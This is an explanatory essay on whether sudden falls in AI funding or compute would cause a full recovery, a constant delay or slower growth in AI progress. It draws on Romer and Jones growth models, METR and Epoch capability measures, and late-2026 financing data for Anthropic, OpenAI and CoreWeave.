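# How funding and compute shocks affect the long-run trend of AI progress

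## What AI progress runs on and what counts as a shock

Funding and compute shocks are sudden falls in the money or computing power available for artificial intelligence (AI). For more than a decade, AI systems have improved rapidly and fairly steadily while companies have put fast-growing amounts of money and computing power into building them. How this trend would respond if growth in these inputs paused is unsettled, and it matters to anyone planning around future AI.

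If AI spending halves in 2027 and recovers in 2030, AI in 2040 might be exactly as capable as it would have been anyway, because researchers caught up once the money came back. It might be three years behind, at the level it would otherwise have reached in 2037. Or the gap might still be widening in 2040, because the years of low spending used up something that later progress needed. To choose between these outcomes, we need to know which inputs AI progress depends on and which of them a given shock takes away.

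### The four inputs

The ingredients are compute, algorithms, data and research talent.

More compute, or computing power, lets developers train bigger models on more data, which improves performance with some regularity. Since 2020, developers of frontier language models (the most capable ones at any given time) have increased their training compute about fivefold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI last updated on 5 November 2026. Among the five largest models, the total increase is roughly 10,000-fold. Developers achieved this growth by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips.

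Algorithms are the design of the network, the training procedure, and the techniques that make a model use its compute well. A single change of method can bring a large improvement. Reasoning models, for example, work through a problem at length before answering. In an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg judged them to be as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models.

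Data means the text, images and code that a model learns from, and increasingly the practice tasks on which it learns by trial and error. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, explains that training compute is proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data, and that developers do best to increase both at about the same rate. Four times the compute therefore requires only twice the data, and the essay concludes that compute will usually run short before data does.

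Talent means the people who decide what to try, write the code and make sense of the results. It is the hardest of the four to measure, since a few researchers with good judgement may matter more than a large staff.

All of these inputs depend on money. Companies spend it on chips, buildings, electricity, salaries, licences to text and experts who write practice tasks. Better algorithms have no price of their own, but companies get them by paying researchers and giving them computers to experiment on. Josh You, writing in Epoch AI's *Publications* in November 2026, estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. He estimated that its compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, and that of its rival OpenAI threefold.

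Figures on Epoch's dashboard can be used to estimate roughly how much of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. The cost of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and since 2023 the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives annual growth of 5.2 times, close to the fivefold growth in training compute, though the figures cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better chips for the rest.

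Halving the budget is therefore a larger shock than it sounds. If spending on training runs was going to rise to 3.5 times this year's level next year and instead falls by half, it will be a seventh of what the trend predicted. Cheaper chips reduce the year-on-year fall in compute from a half to about a quarter. But chips would have become cheaper anyway, so compute is still a seventh of what it would have been on the no-shock path (the path AI would have taken without the shock).

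### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train one model. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ operations. Developers also need experiment compute, which their researchers use to find and test better methods before a big run. Research compute includes both training and experiment compute, but not the compute used to serve customers.

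Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so it measures gains from more compute and from better algorithms on one scale. Suppose a company trains a new model with 4 times the compute of its old one, using new methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result. The new methods are 3 times as efficient, so the new model has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute. It should perform about as well as a model trained with the old methods on 12 times the old compute.

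Because the two factors multiply, either can keep raising the total when the other stops growing. If the 3 in the example is a yearly rate and compute stops growing, better methods alone would produce the same twelvefold gain in about two years and three months. That holds only if researchers can keep finding better methods without more compute, which is disputed.

The growth rate of training compute is fairly well established. Epoch AI's central estimate is 5 times a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6, and an earlier Epoch AI study recommended 4 to 5 times as the baseline for forecasts. Even this modest uncertainty compounds, since over five years fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and sixfold growth by nearly 7,800. Growth may also slow without any shock, because training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. The total computing power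 of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are much less certain. Epoch's dashboard has none, and Ho called his February 2026 guide to the subject "The least understood driver of AI progress". The compute-based framework cites a 2022 estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu that the training compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved about every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold efficiency gain per year. That estimate has wide uncertainty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests at once, gives estimates that are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

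"Algorithmic progress" is hard to measure partly because, in practice, it means whatever improvement the growth of compute does not explain. Epoch includes better data and training techniques in it, along with better algorithms. Gains on a single test can also come from tricks that help nowhere else, which would make general progress look faster than it is. Reasoning models also use extra compute while they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. A figure of 2 or 3 times a year is a reasonable rough estimate, but the difference between 2 and 3 is too uncertain to rely on.

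### Two yardsticks for capability

Effective compute measures the inputs to a model, so forecasters need a separate measure of capabilities to judge whether AI is "three years behind". They mostly use two.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent, which is a model equipped with tools, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success, and the 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon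 measures the difficulty of tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a more recent doubling time of about four months.

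The newest estimates are also the least reliable. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but Understanding AI points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. The models were nearing the limit of what the test could measure. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent.

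METR has since extended the test to much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in an update published on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's summary, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but judgement lags behind coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful.

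Two further cautions apply to claims about delay. First, time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the measure, reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require the model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Second, increasing the horizon by the same multiple is not equally hard at every point on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A shock that set the horizon back by one doubling would therefore represent a greater loss of progress at some points than at others.

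The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Its zero and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. A 10-point gain is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top places, but Epoch had re-estimated the index with a new statistical model on 4 November, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

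The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to the recent METR trend. This agreement is only partly reassuring because both measures rely on tasks that a computer can grade.

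Both trends have accelerated. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration of the ECI to April 2024 and a 40 percent acceleration of the time horizon to October 2024. There may have been another since. METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they were confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the reason. They attributed most of the acceleration to the help that researchers get from AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If it is right, the no-shock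 path is steeper than the past trend, and AI now supplies some of the research talent, so a loss of compute would also reduce that talent.

Critics think both measures overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. He argues that AI completes much shorter tasks on real research work, and that at OpenAI the length of those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Epoch's own trial also suggests that the measured level is too high. Kelly Hong gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, real tasks from the institute's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If the measures overstated only the level, they could still be used to compare a path with a shock to one without, because the error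 would affect both alike. But if they also overstate growth, as Naam argues, a three-year delay on the benchmarks may not mean a three-year delay in useful work.

### Funding shocks and compute shocks

A funding shock is a sudden fall in the money available for AI, or a sudden rise in the cost of that money. An example would be lenders doubling the interest rate they charge to finance data centres from 6 to 12 percent. The sell-off in AI shares and debt since October 2026 has made a funding shock a real possibility. A compute shock is a sudden fall in the amount of computing power available for AI, or in how fast that amount grows, whatever the cause.

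The first often brings on the second, but a compute shock can arrive while money is plentiful. The United States restricts the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, and no amount of cash in a Chinese company's account lifts the restriction. Ben Cottier of Epoch estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. (One site is a crude indicator for a country, and weaker domestic chip-making is part of the story too.)

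Physical shortages can do the same. The largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, about what a million American homes use, and a finished data centre cannot run without a grid connection. AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory, so if memory factories sell out, chip-makers cannot ship more processors, however many orders they have. A government that bans building data centres stops projects that already have financing.

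A funding shock can take some time to affect compute. A company's installed chips keep working when its share price falls. A gigawatt site also takes about two years to build, so the sites that open this year result from decisions made around 2024.

The distinction between a funding shock and a compute shock matters most for what a company has left to work with. A company that has money but cannot get chips can still hire researchers, buy data and look for methods that make better use of the hardware it owns. Running out of money forces it to cut back on everything at once, including the people who would have found those methods.

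## Delay, lower level and slower growth

A funding or compute shock could leave AI progress in one of three positions by 2040. In a full recovery, AI returns to the path it would have followed without the shock. Under a constant delay, growth returns to its old rate, but every later milestone arrives the same number of years late. Under slower growth, the growth rate stays lower, so each milestone is delayed by more than the one before it.

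Steady exponential growth in effective compute is a straight line when plotted over time on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up multiplies the amount by ten. The line's slope is the growth rate. A shock bends the line downwards. In a full recovery, the line later becomes steeper than it was before the shock, until it rejoins the original trend. In a constant delay, it ends up parallel to the original trend, below and to the right of it. With slower growth, it stays flatter than the original trend, and the gap between them keeps widening.

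Full recovery therefore requires more than people usually mean by the word. If growth runs at half its usual rate for three years, progress falls a year and a half behind, and catching up takes another three years at one and a half times the usual rate. If growth only returns to its usual rate, progress stays a year and a half behind permanently. A company whose budget in 2030 is back at its 2026 level may say that it has recovered, but its budget is four years behind its earlier trend.

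### A lower level is a delay

Economists call a constant delay a "level effect" and slower growth a "growth effect". When growth is exponential, a permanently lower level is the same loss as a constant delay. The vertical gap between two parallel lines on the chart is a ratio of levels, and the horizontal gap is a number of years. If the efficiency of algorithms triples every year and a shock permanently halves it relative to its original path, it is late by ln 2/ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. In general, a path that is lower by a factor of k is late by (ln k)/g years, where g is the yearly growth rate in logarithmic units (ln 3, or about 1.10, for a yearly tripling).

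The faster something grows, the shorter the delay from a given proportional loss, so even a large loss can cause only a short delay when growth is fast. Income per person in the United States grows slowly, at about 1.8 percent a year, and at that pace a halving would set it back 39 years.

So the contrast to keep in mind is between a delay that stops growing and one that doesn't. For the second kind there is a simple formula. Let g be the old growth rate and g' the new one. A milestone due T years after the shock lies a distance gT up the chart, and at the new rate the climb takes gT/g' years. The milestone is therefore late by

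T(g/g' − 1) years.

With growth halved, a milestone due in 4 years takes 8 and one due in 10 years takes 20. Losing a fifth of the growth rate is much milder: the milestone due in 4 years takes 5. (Halving here means halving the slope. Half of a yearly tripling is growth of √3, or about 1.7 times, a year, so that two years do the work of one.)

### How research becomes progress

Which outcome follows from a shock depends on how research effort turns into better methods. Growth economists have a standard equation for this:

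dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of technology, which for AI means the efficiency of algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the research input, which economists usually measure by the number of researchers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies the equation to AI and uses experiment compute instead.

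The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more research goes on at once. If it is 1, twice the research brings twice the progress. Below 1, some of the extra work duplicates what others are doing. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder further improvement becomes as the technology advances. This is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

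If β is zero, A drops out of the right-hand side, and a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage improvement every year. If β is above zero, each advance makes the next 1% improvement harder to find, so growth slows when the number of researchers is fixed. Steady growth then requires research inputs to keep growing, and A eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

The case β = 0 comes from Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). Romer argued that researchers build on earlier discoveries, so an engineer today gets more done than an equally trained one a century ago. He assumed that researchers' productivity rises in exact proportion to the stock of knowledge, and acknowledged that this makes unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the assumption partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent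 history that research opportunities were running out.

In Romer's model, a permanent cut in research lowers growth permanently. If half the researchers leave and never return, technology advances at half its old rate from then on, and the milestone due in 4 years takes 8. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) instead sets β above zero, so further progress gets harder as technology advances. The same cut still halves growth at first, but because technology advances more slowly, the difficulty also rises more slowly. Growth climbs back to its old rate as long as research inputs resume growing at theirs, and the lasting effect is a lower level of technology, which amounts to a constant delay.

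### Why Jones rejected Romer's model

In Romer's model, growth is proportional to the amount of research, so more research should mean faster growth. Jones (1995) objected in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* that this had not happened. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it more than tripled between 1965 and 1987. Yet productivity growth showed no trend in the United States and fell in Japan.

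Romer's model could still hold if something else had slowed growth by just enough to offset the rise in research. Jones thought this far-fetched because the offsetting force would have had to grow exponentially.

Other economists found a better way to defend Romer's result that a lasting cut in research lowers growth for good. In their models, which Jones (1998) reviews in *Growth*, a bigger economy makes a greater variety of products. As total research rises, researchers spread out over more products, so the number working on each product and the growth rate stay the same. Jones points out that the result holds only if the number of products grows exactly as fast as the population. If it grows a little faster or slower, the models turn into one of the two older ones.

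If this defence is right, research on any single product should be as productive as ever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this on individual products in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doublings have continued, but each one now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

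In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research budgets of some 40 chip-makers and equipment suppliers and divided the total by the wage of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while chip density kept growing at about 35 percent a year. Research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, therefore fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. Counting only research closely tied to semiconductors, it still fell by a factor of 8. The same pattern appears in crop yields, medicine and the sales of individual companies, with a few exceptions. On one measure, cotton research became more productive, and cancer research did so for about a decade before its productivity fell.

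Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary, objected to the word "harder". Chips had become some 32 million times as dense, so each researcher was adding far more transistors than a researcher in 1971, and the commentary questioned why a constant percentage gain should be the natural baseline. The objection to the word is fair, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. But percentage growth is the relevant measure for the question of delay, because the AI trend is exponential.

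Moore's law also shows that research productivity can fall steeply even when β is small. Dividing the 7 percent yearly fall in productivity by the 35 percent yearly growth in chip density gives a β of only 0.2, compared with about 3 for the American economy as a whole. Chip research became less productive so quickly mainly because the industry made so much progress, which it achieved by adding many researchers.

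Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling in almost every area they studied, so β = 0 is a poor starting assumption for AI algorithms. None of this evidence determines the actual value of β for them.

### Three shocks to research inputs

To see what a β above zero implies, take the simplest case, β = λ = 1, and suppose research inputs triple every year before the shock. Only the ratio of the two exponents affects the long-run growth rate, and a ratio of 1 is plausible, since Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI. With these values, efficiency is proportional to the total of all research ever done. When research triples every year, so does that total.

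The table shows how the efficiency of algorithms, starting from 1, changes in the years after three different shocks at year zero. In the first, inputs halve at once and then resume tripling. In the second, inputs keep growing but at half the old rate, 1.7 times a year. In the third, inputs stay at their current level.

| Years after the shock | No shock | Inputs halve once | Input growth halves | Inputs freeze |
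|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 27 | 14 | 9.4 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 243 | 122 | 30 | 6.5 |

When inputs halve once, efficiency eventually falls to half the no-shock level, equivalent to the constant delay of 0.63 years worked out above. Efficiency is 0.37 years behind after one year, 0.54 after two and 0.60 after three. The delay builds up gradually because research done before the shock, which is not delayed, still makes up much of the total at first. If the compute for training runs also halves and then resumes its growth, it is 0.63 years behind from the first day, so effective compute also ends up 0.63 years behind.

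Changing λ or β alters how fast the delay builds up but not its final length. The short-run value of λ is probably lower than the long-run value. Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplication and talent shortages are worst when research expands suddenly. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that has to halve its experiments quickly will drop the duplicates and the weakest ideas first, and may lose much less than half its progress in the first year. But if its inputs never catch up, the delay will still reach seven and a half months.

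Halving the growth rate of inputs eventually halves the rate of progress, which then stays halved. The delay formula somewhat overstates the early delay because it assumes that progress slows at once. Here it slows over a couple of years, so the 81-fold improvement due in 4 years takes about 6.8 years rather than 8. After that, each further year of scheduled progress takes two years. Something similar may have happened to the world economy, whose growth stopped accelerating around the middle of the twentieth century. Epoch AI uses the same model to explain this by slower population growth, which slowed the growth in the number of people who could have new ideas.

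If inputs are frozen, researchers keep making discoveries, but efficiency rises only 4.3-fold in three years instead of 27-fold. The growth rate keeps falling, from tripling every year to about 29 percent a year by the end of year three, and reaching the full 27-fold gain would take almost 24 years. These results depend heavily on β. With the Moore's law value of 0.2, the three-year gain is about 12.6-fold, and with the economy-wide value of about 3, it is 2.2-fold. Romer's model would give the full 27-fold gain. With β at 0.2, the equation implies that if the chip industry had frozen research at its 1971 level, chip density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three millionfold, which amounts to 20 years of progress in 43 years.

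Suppose inputs stay flat for three years and then triple every year again. Each level of input then arrives three years later than it would have without the freeze. Efficiency is only 1.7 years behind when growth resumes, because research continued during the freeze. Three years after that, it is 2.9 years behind. The delay approaches three years as research grows and the work done during the freeze becomes a very small share of the total.

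More generally, if research inputs run D years late, progress also runs D years late in the long run. Jones (2021) shows in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that once growth is steady, the stock of ideas depends only on the current level of research inputs (raised to the power λ/β). If inputs are at the level they would have reached D years earlier without the delay, then so is the stock of ideas.

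By the same reasoning, efficiency in Jones's model recovers fully if inputs return to their no-shock path. If the first shock ends after three years and inputs jump from half to the full amount, efficiency two years later is 230 instead of 243, a delay of under three weeks. In Romer's model, with inputs otherwise constant, three years at half strength permanently delay progress by a year and a half. Both kinds of cut therefore do more lasting harm in Romer's model, where a temporary cut causes a constant delay instead of a full recovery, and a permanent cut causes slower growth instead of a constant delay. Neither model includes hysteresis, a lasting effect of a cause that has itself passed, such as when a research team breaks up and never re-forms.

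### Where the definitions come under strain

So far we have assumed that progress without the shock would follow a straight line. When it wouldn't, a delay, a lower level and slower growth are harder to tell apart, and sometimes harder to define.

A constant delay and a permanently lower level are different if growth accelerates, which is a realistic possibility given that both main measures of AI capability have sped up since 2024. A one-year delay puts AI at the level the no-shock path reached a year earlier. If capability triples every year, that is a third of the no-shock path's current level. If growth later speeds up to sixfold a year, the same delay leaves AI at a sixth, so the proportional gap widens even though the delay stays constant. Anyone forecasting under acceleration therefore has to specify which of the two they mean.

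In Romer's model, if inputs triple every year, the growth rate also triples every year. Jones took this explosive prediction as a reason to reject the model. If inputs are halved once and then resume tripling, growth is lower at every later date than it would have been. The delay still tends to 0.63 years, as in Jones's model, because inputs that are 0.63 years late produce growth rates that are 0.63 years late. Even so, the ratio between the paths with and without the shock grows without limit, so a competitor who escaped the shock would pull further and further ahead.

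A trend with a ceiling creates the opposite illusion, making a lasting delay look like a full recovery. For example, if AI scores 50 percent on a test and its odds of answering correctly triple every year, a shock that delays AI by one year opens a gap of 25 points after a year. The gap shrinks to about 2 points after four years and to less than a third of a point after six, even though AI is still a year late. Dates are therefore more robust than scores, and one can compare when AI passed 90 percent with when it would have done so without the shock. A test without a nearby ceiling is better still, though the longest time-horizon tasks show how difficult it is to keep tests hard enough for new models.

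Delay is hardest to measure when the trend was about to slow anyway. It is defined relative to the path without the shock, which nobody can observe, and the old trend may be a poor substitute for that path. Jones estimates that population growth, the only lasting source of growth in his model, supplied only about 20 percent of US economic growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from changes that cannot continue indefinitely, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people doing research. On that view, growth was always likely to slow, even without a shock. AI may be in a similar position. The compute path that Whitfill and colleagues built from OpenAI's own spending forecasts follows its old trend only until about 2028 and then flattens.

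The wrong baseline can make a constant delay look like slower growth, as a made-up example shows. Suppose AI was going to advance at full speed until the start of 2028 and at half speed from then on. A shock wipes out all progress during 2027, after which AI advances at half speed, as it would have without the shock. By the start of 2032, AI has made two full-speed years of progress since the start of 2027. Extending the full-speed trend in a straight line gives five, so against that baseline AI is three years behind and losing another half-year every year. On the true no-shock path, AI would have made three. Against that path it is two years behind, because the missing year of progress takes two years at half speed, and the gap is steady.

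The one-year shock causes a two-year delay because it removes a year of fast growth, and after the slowdown it takes two years to make the same progress. If the slowdown came when AI reached a certain scale, such as a limit on the size of training runs, rather than on a fixed date, the shock would postpone the slowdown too, and the delay would be one year. Forecasters who agree about the shock can therefore disagree about the delay if they expect growth to slow for different reasons.

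### Why a few years of data cannot settle it

Even with a perfectly straight no-shock path, it is hard to tell from the first years after a shock which outcome is under way. The table above shows this even without measurement error. After one year, efficiency is lowest where inputs halved once, although that shock will do the least lasting damage. After two years, efficiency is exactly 5 both where inputs halved once, which delays progress by a constant seven and a half months, and where input growth halved permanently, which also halves the rate of progress.

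An observer could compare growth as well as levels. During the second year, efficiency rises 2.5-fold in the first case and about twofold in the second. Current estimates of algorithmic efficiency are too uncertain to tell these rates apart.

Time horizons are easier to measure but have the same problem. Suppose that two years after a shock, AI is one year behind. This could be a constant one-year delay or growth at half speed. After two more years, AI would still be one year behind if the delay were constant, but two years behind if growth were at half speed. If time horizons normally double every four months, that extra year would make them differ by a factor of eight. METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13. Averaging over many models would reduce the uncertainty, but it wouldn't remove errors that all the models share, such as those from running out of long tasks.

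Economists have much longer data series, but they are not much better able to tell a delay from slower growth. Jones fitted a trend line to American income per person between 1880 and 1929 and extended it to 1987, past the Great Depression and a world war. The line overestimated 1987 income by only about 5 percent. At 1.8 percent growth, that is nearly three years of growth, and it could be either a constant delay or the accumulated result of slightly slower growth, though the result is usually cited as evidence of remarkable stability. Jones also compared 1880–1929 with 1950–1987 and found that average growth had changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the 95 percent interval ran from −1.69 to +1.88 points, so almost ninety years of data could not rule out a doubling of the growth rate.

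Whether growth appears to have slowed also depends on where the chart starts. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) reports that growth averaged 2.20 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74 percent after 1970, which looks like a slowdown on a chart that starts in 1950. But growth had averaged 1.75 percent from 1870 to 1929, so on a chart that starts in 1870 it looks like a return to normal.

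It should be possible to tell a level effect from a growth effect sooner in AI than in the wider economy. Under Jones's equation, the speed at which growth settles after a shock depends on how fast research inputs are growing. With λ at 1 and inputs tripling every year, half the adjustment takes about seven and a half months, and Whitfill and colleagues also put it on the order of months. American research effort grew by only 4.3 percent a year, and at that rate half the adjustment takes 16 years. Jones also found that a lasting rise in a country's investment rate raises growth for no more than eight to ten years, so anyone who measured growth after five years would have mistaken a level effect for a growth effect.

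Two years after the shock, the two cases in the table have identical efficiency, but research inputs are tripling every year in one and growing 1.7-fold a year in the other. If Jones's equation is roughly right for AI, the growth rate of spending on research compute should show, well before benchmarks do, whether a delay will keep growing.

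## How a loss of funding becomes a loss of compute

Growth in spending on research compute may be the best early indicator of a lasting slowdown, but a financial shock affects it only through a series of steps. Share and bond prices fall, and finance becomes more expensive or harder to get. Companies then cut capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. As a result, the stock of working chips grows more slowly, and researchers get less computing power than they would have had. Each step can take months or years and may absorb part of the shock.

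By early December 2026, the sell-off in AI shares and debt that began in October had made it harder for some of the companies that build and use data centres to raise money, but reported spending had not fallen.

### Share and bond prices

The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, many of them in technology, set a record of about 31,361 points on 6 October. On 25 November it briefly traded 20 percent below that record and closed about 17 percent below it, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). Chip shares fell much further, and the Philadelphia index of semiconductor companies was more than 43 percent below its June record that day (CNA, 2026). But the index had risen so much earlier in the year that on 2 December it was still up 35.9 percent for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor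 Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

When a company's share price falls, it can raise less by selling new shares, but it keeps the money it has already raised. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November. Within a week they had traded as low as $73.85, but this did not reduce what Anthropic had raised. The sale brought in $81 billion, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026), with about $79 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. That is enough to cover the $70 billion that Anthropic's deals oblige it to spend on computing power and infrastructure in the next 12 months. Its commitments total $900 billion, about half due by 2030 and the other half by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and it will need revenue or new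 financing for nearly all of that.

Bond prices have a more direct effect, because the yield on a company's existing bonds is a good guide to the yield it would have to offer on new ones. The clearest case is CoreWeave, which buys AI chips largely with borrowed money and rents them to companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Bonds it issued in June at a yield of 9.675 percent yielded about 15 percent by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). On 25 November the yield on its bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18 percent.

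The biggest spenders can borrow at much lower rates than CoreWeave. A German market report, *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, lists yields for 1 December of 16.17 percent for CoreWeave, 8.67 percent for the software and cloud company Oracle and 5.47 percent for Amazon. The US government was paying about 5 percent on ten-year debt at the time, so Amazon's borrowing costs had risen mostly because interest rates in general were high.

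### The cost and supply of finance

Even CoreWeave could still borrow cheaply if its loans were backed by more than its own promise to repay. At the end of November, its banks began selling a $4.3 billion loan secured by AI chips that Meta has contracted to use, at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. Investors offered more than $10 billion, and CoreWeave got a lower rate. Its chief executive had told investors in November that, at current rates, the company would take on no more unsecured debt and would fund most further investment with loans backed by customer contracts.

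A funding shock of this kind changes which data centres get built before it changes how many. A site backed by Meta goes ahead, but one that CoreWeave might have built in the hope of finding customers later probably doesn't.

CoreWeave depends heavily on outside finance. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $23.6 billion in cash on property and equipment, while its operations brought in $5.6 billion, according to *הימורים על פשיטת רגל* in the Israeli newspaper Globes. Its interest in the third quarter was $846 million, more than four times its operating profit. It owes $47.5 billion, of which nearly $11 billion is due in 2027. It had $5.7 billion of unused credit at the end of September, however, and its managers expect existing sources of finance to cover its obligations for the next year.

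OpenAI depends more on investors than on lenders, and investors have become harder to persuade. In September it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and moved its share listing to the first half of 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026).

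OpenAI's revenue has also stalled. Annualised revenue, which usually means one month's sales multiplied by 12, was close to $50 billion at the end of September and $50 billion at the end of November. OpenAI had expected nearly 20 percent more, as Deutscher reported in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (2026). Media reports in late September had put the figure at about $70 billion, but the difference does not reflect a fall in sales. Reuters' *OpenAI's annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* explains that the higher figure came from investors trying to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which, unlike OpenAI, counts sales made through cloud partners.

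OpenAI is on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to a report relayed by Reuters (2026). At that rate, a $20 billion round would last about six months. The 2027 estimate assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue stayed at November's rate throughout 2027, it would fall $55 billion short, and OpenAI would have to raise far more or spend far less. The $122 billion it raised earlier in 2026 gives it some time.

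### Capital expenditure

The four largest hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta) spent $202 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 108 percent more than a year earlier, according to a report by the investment bank Jefferies that ANI (2026) summarised. This figure cannot show whether the sell-off affected spending, because the quarter ended on 30 September and the sell-off began only after the Nasdaq-100 reached its record six days later.

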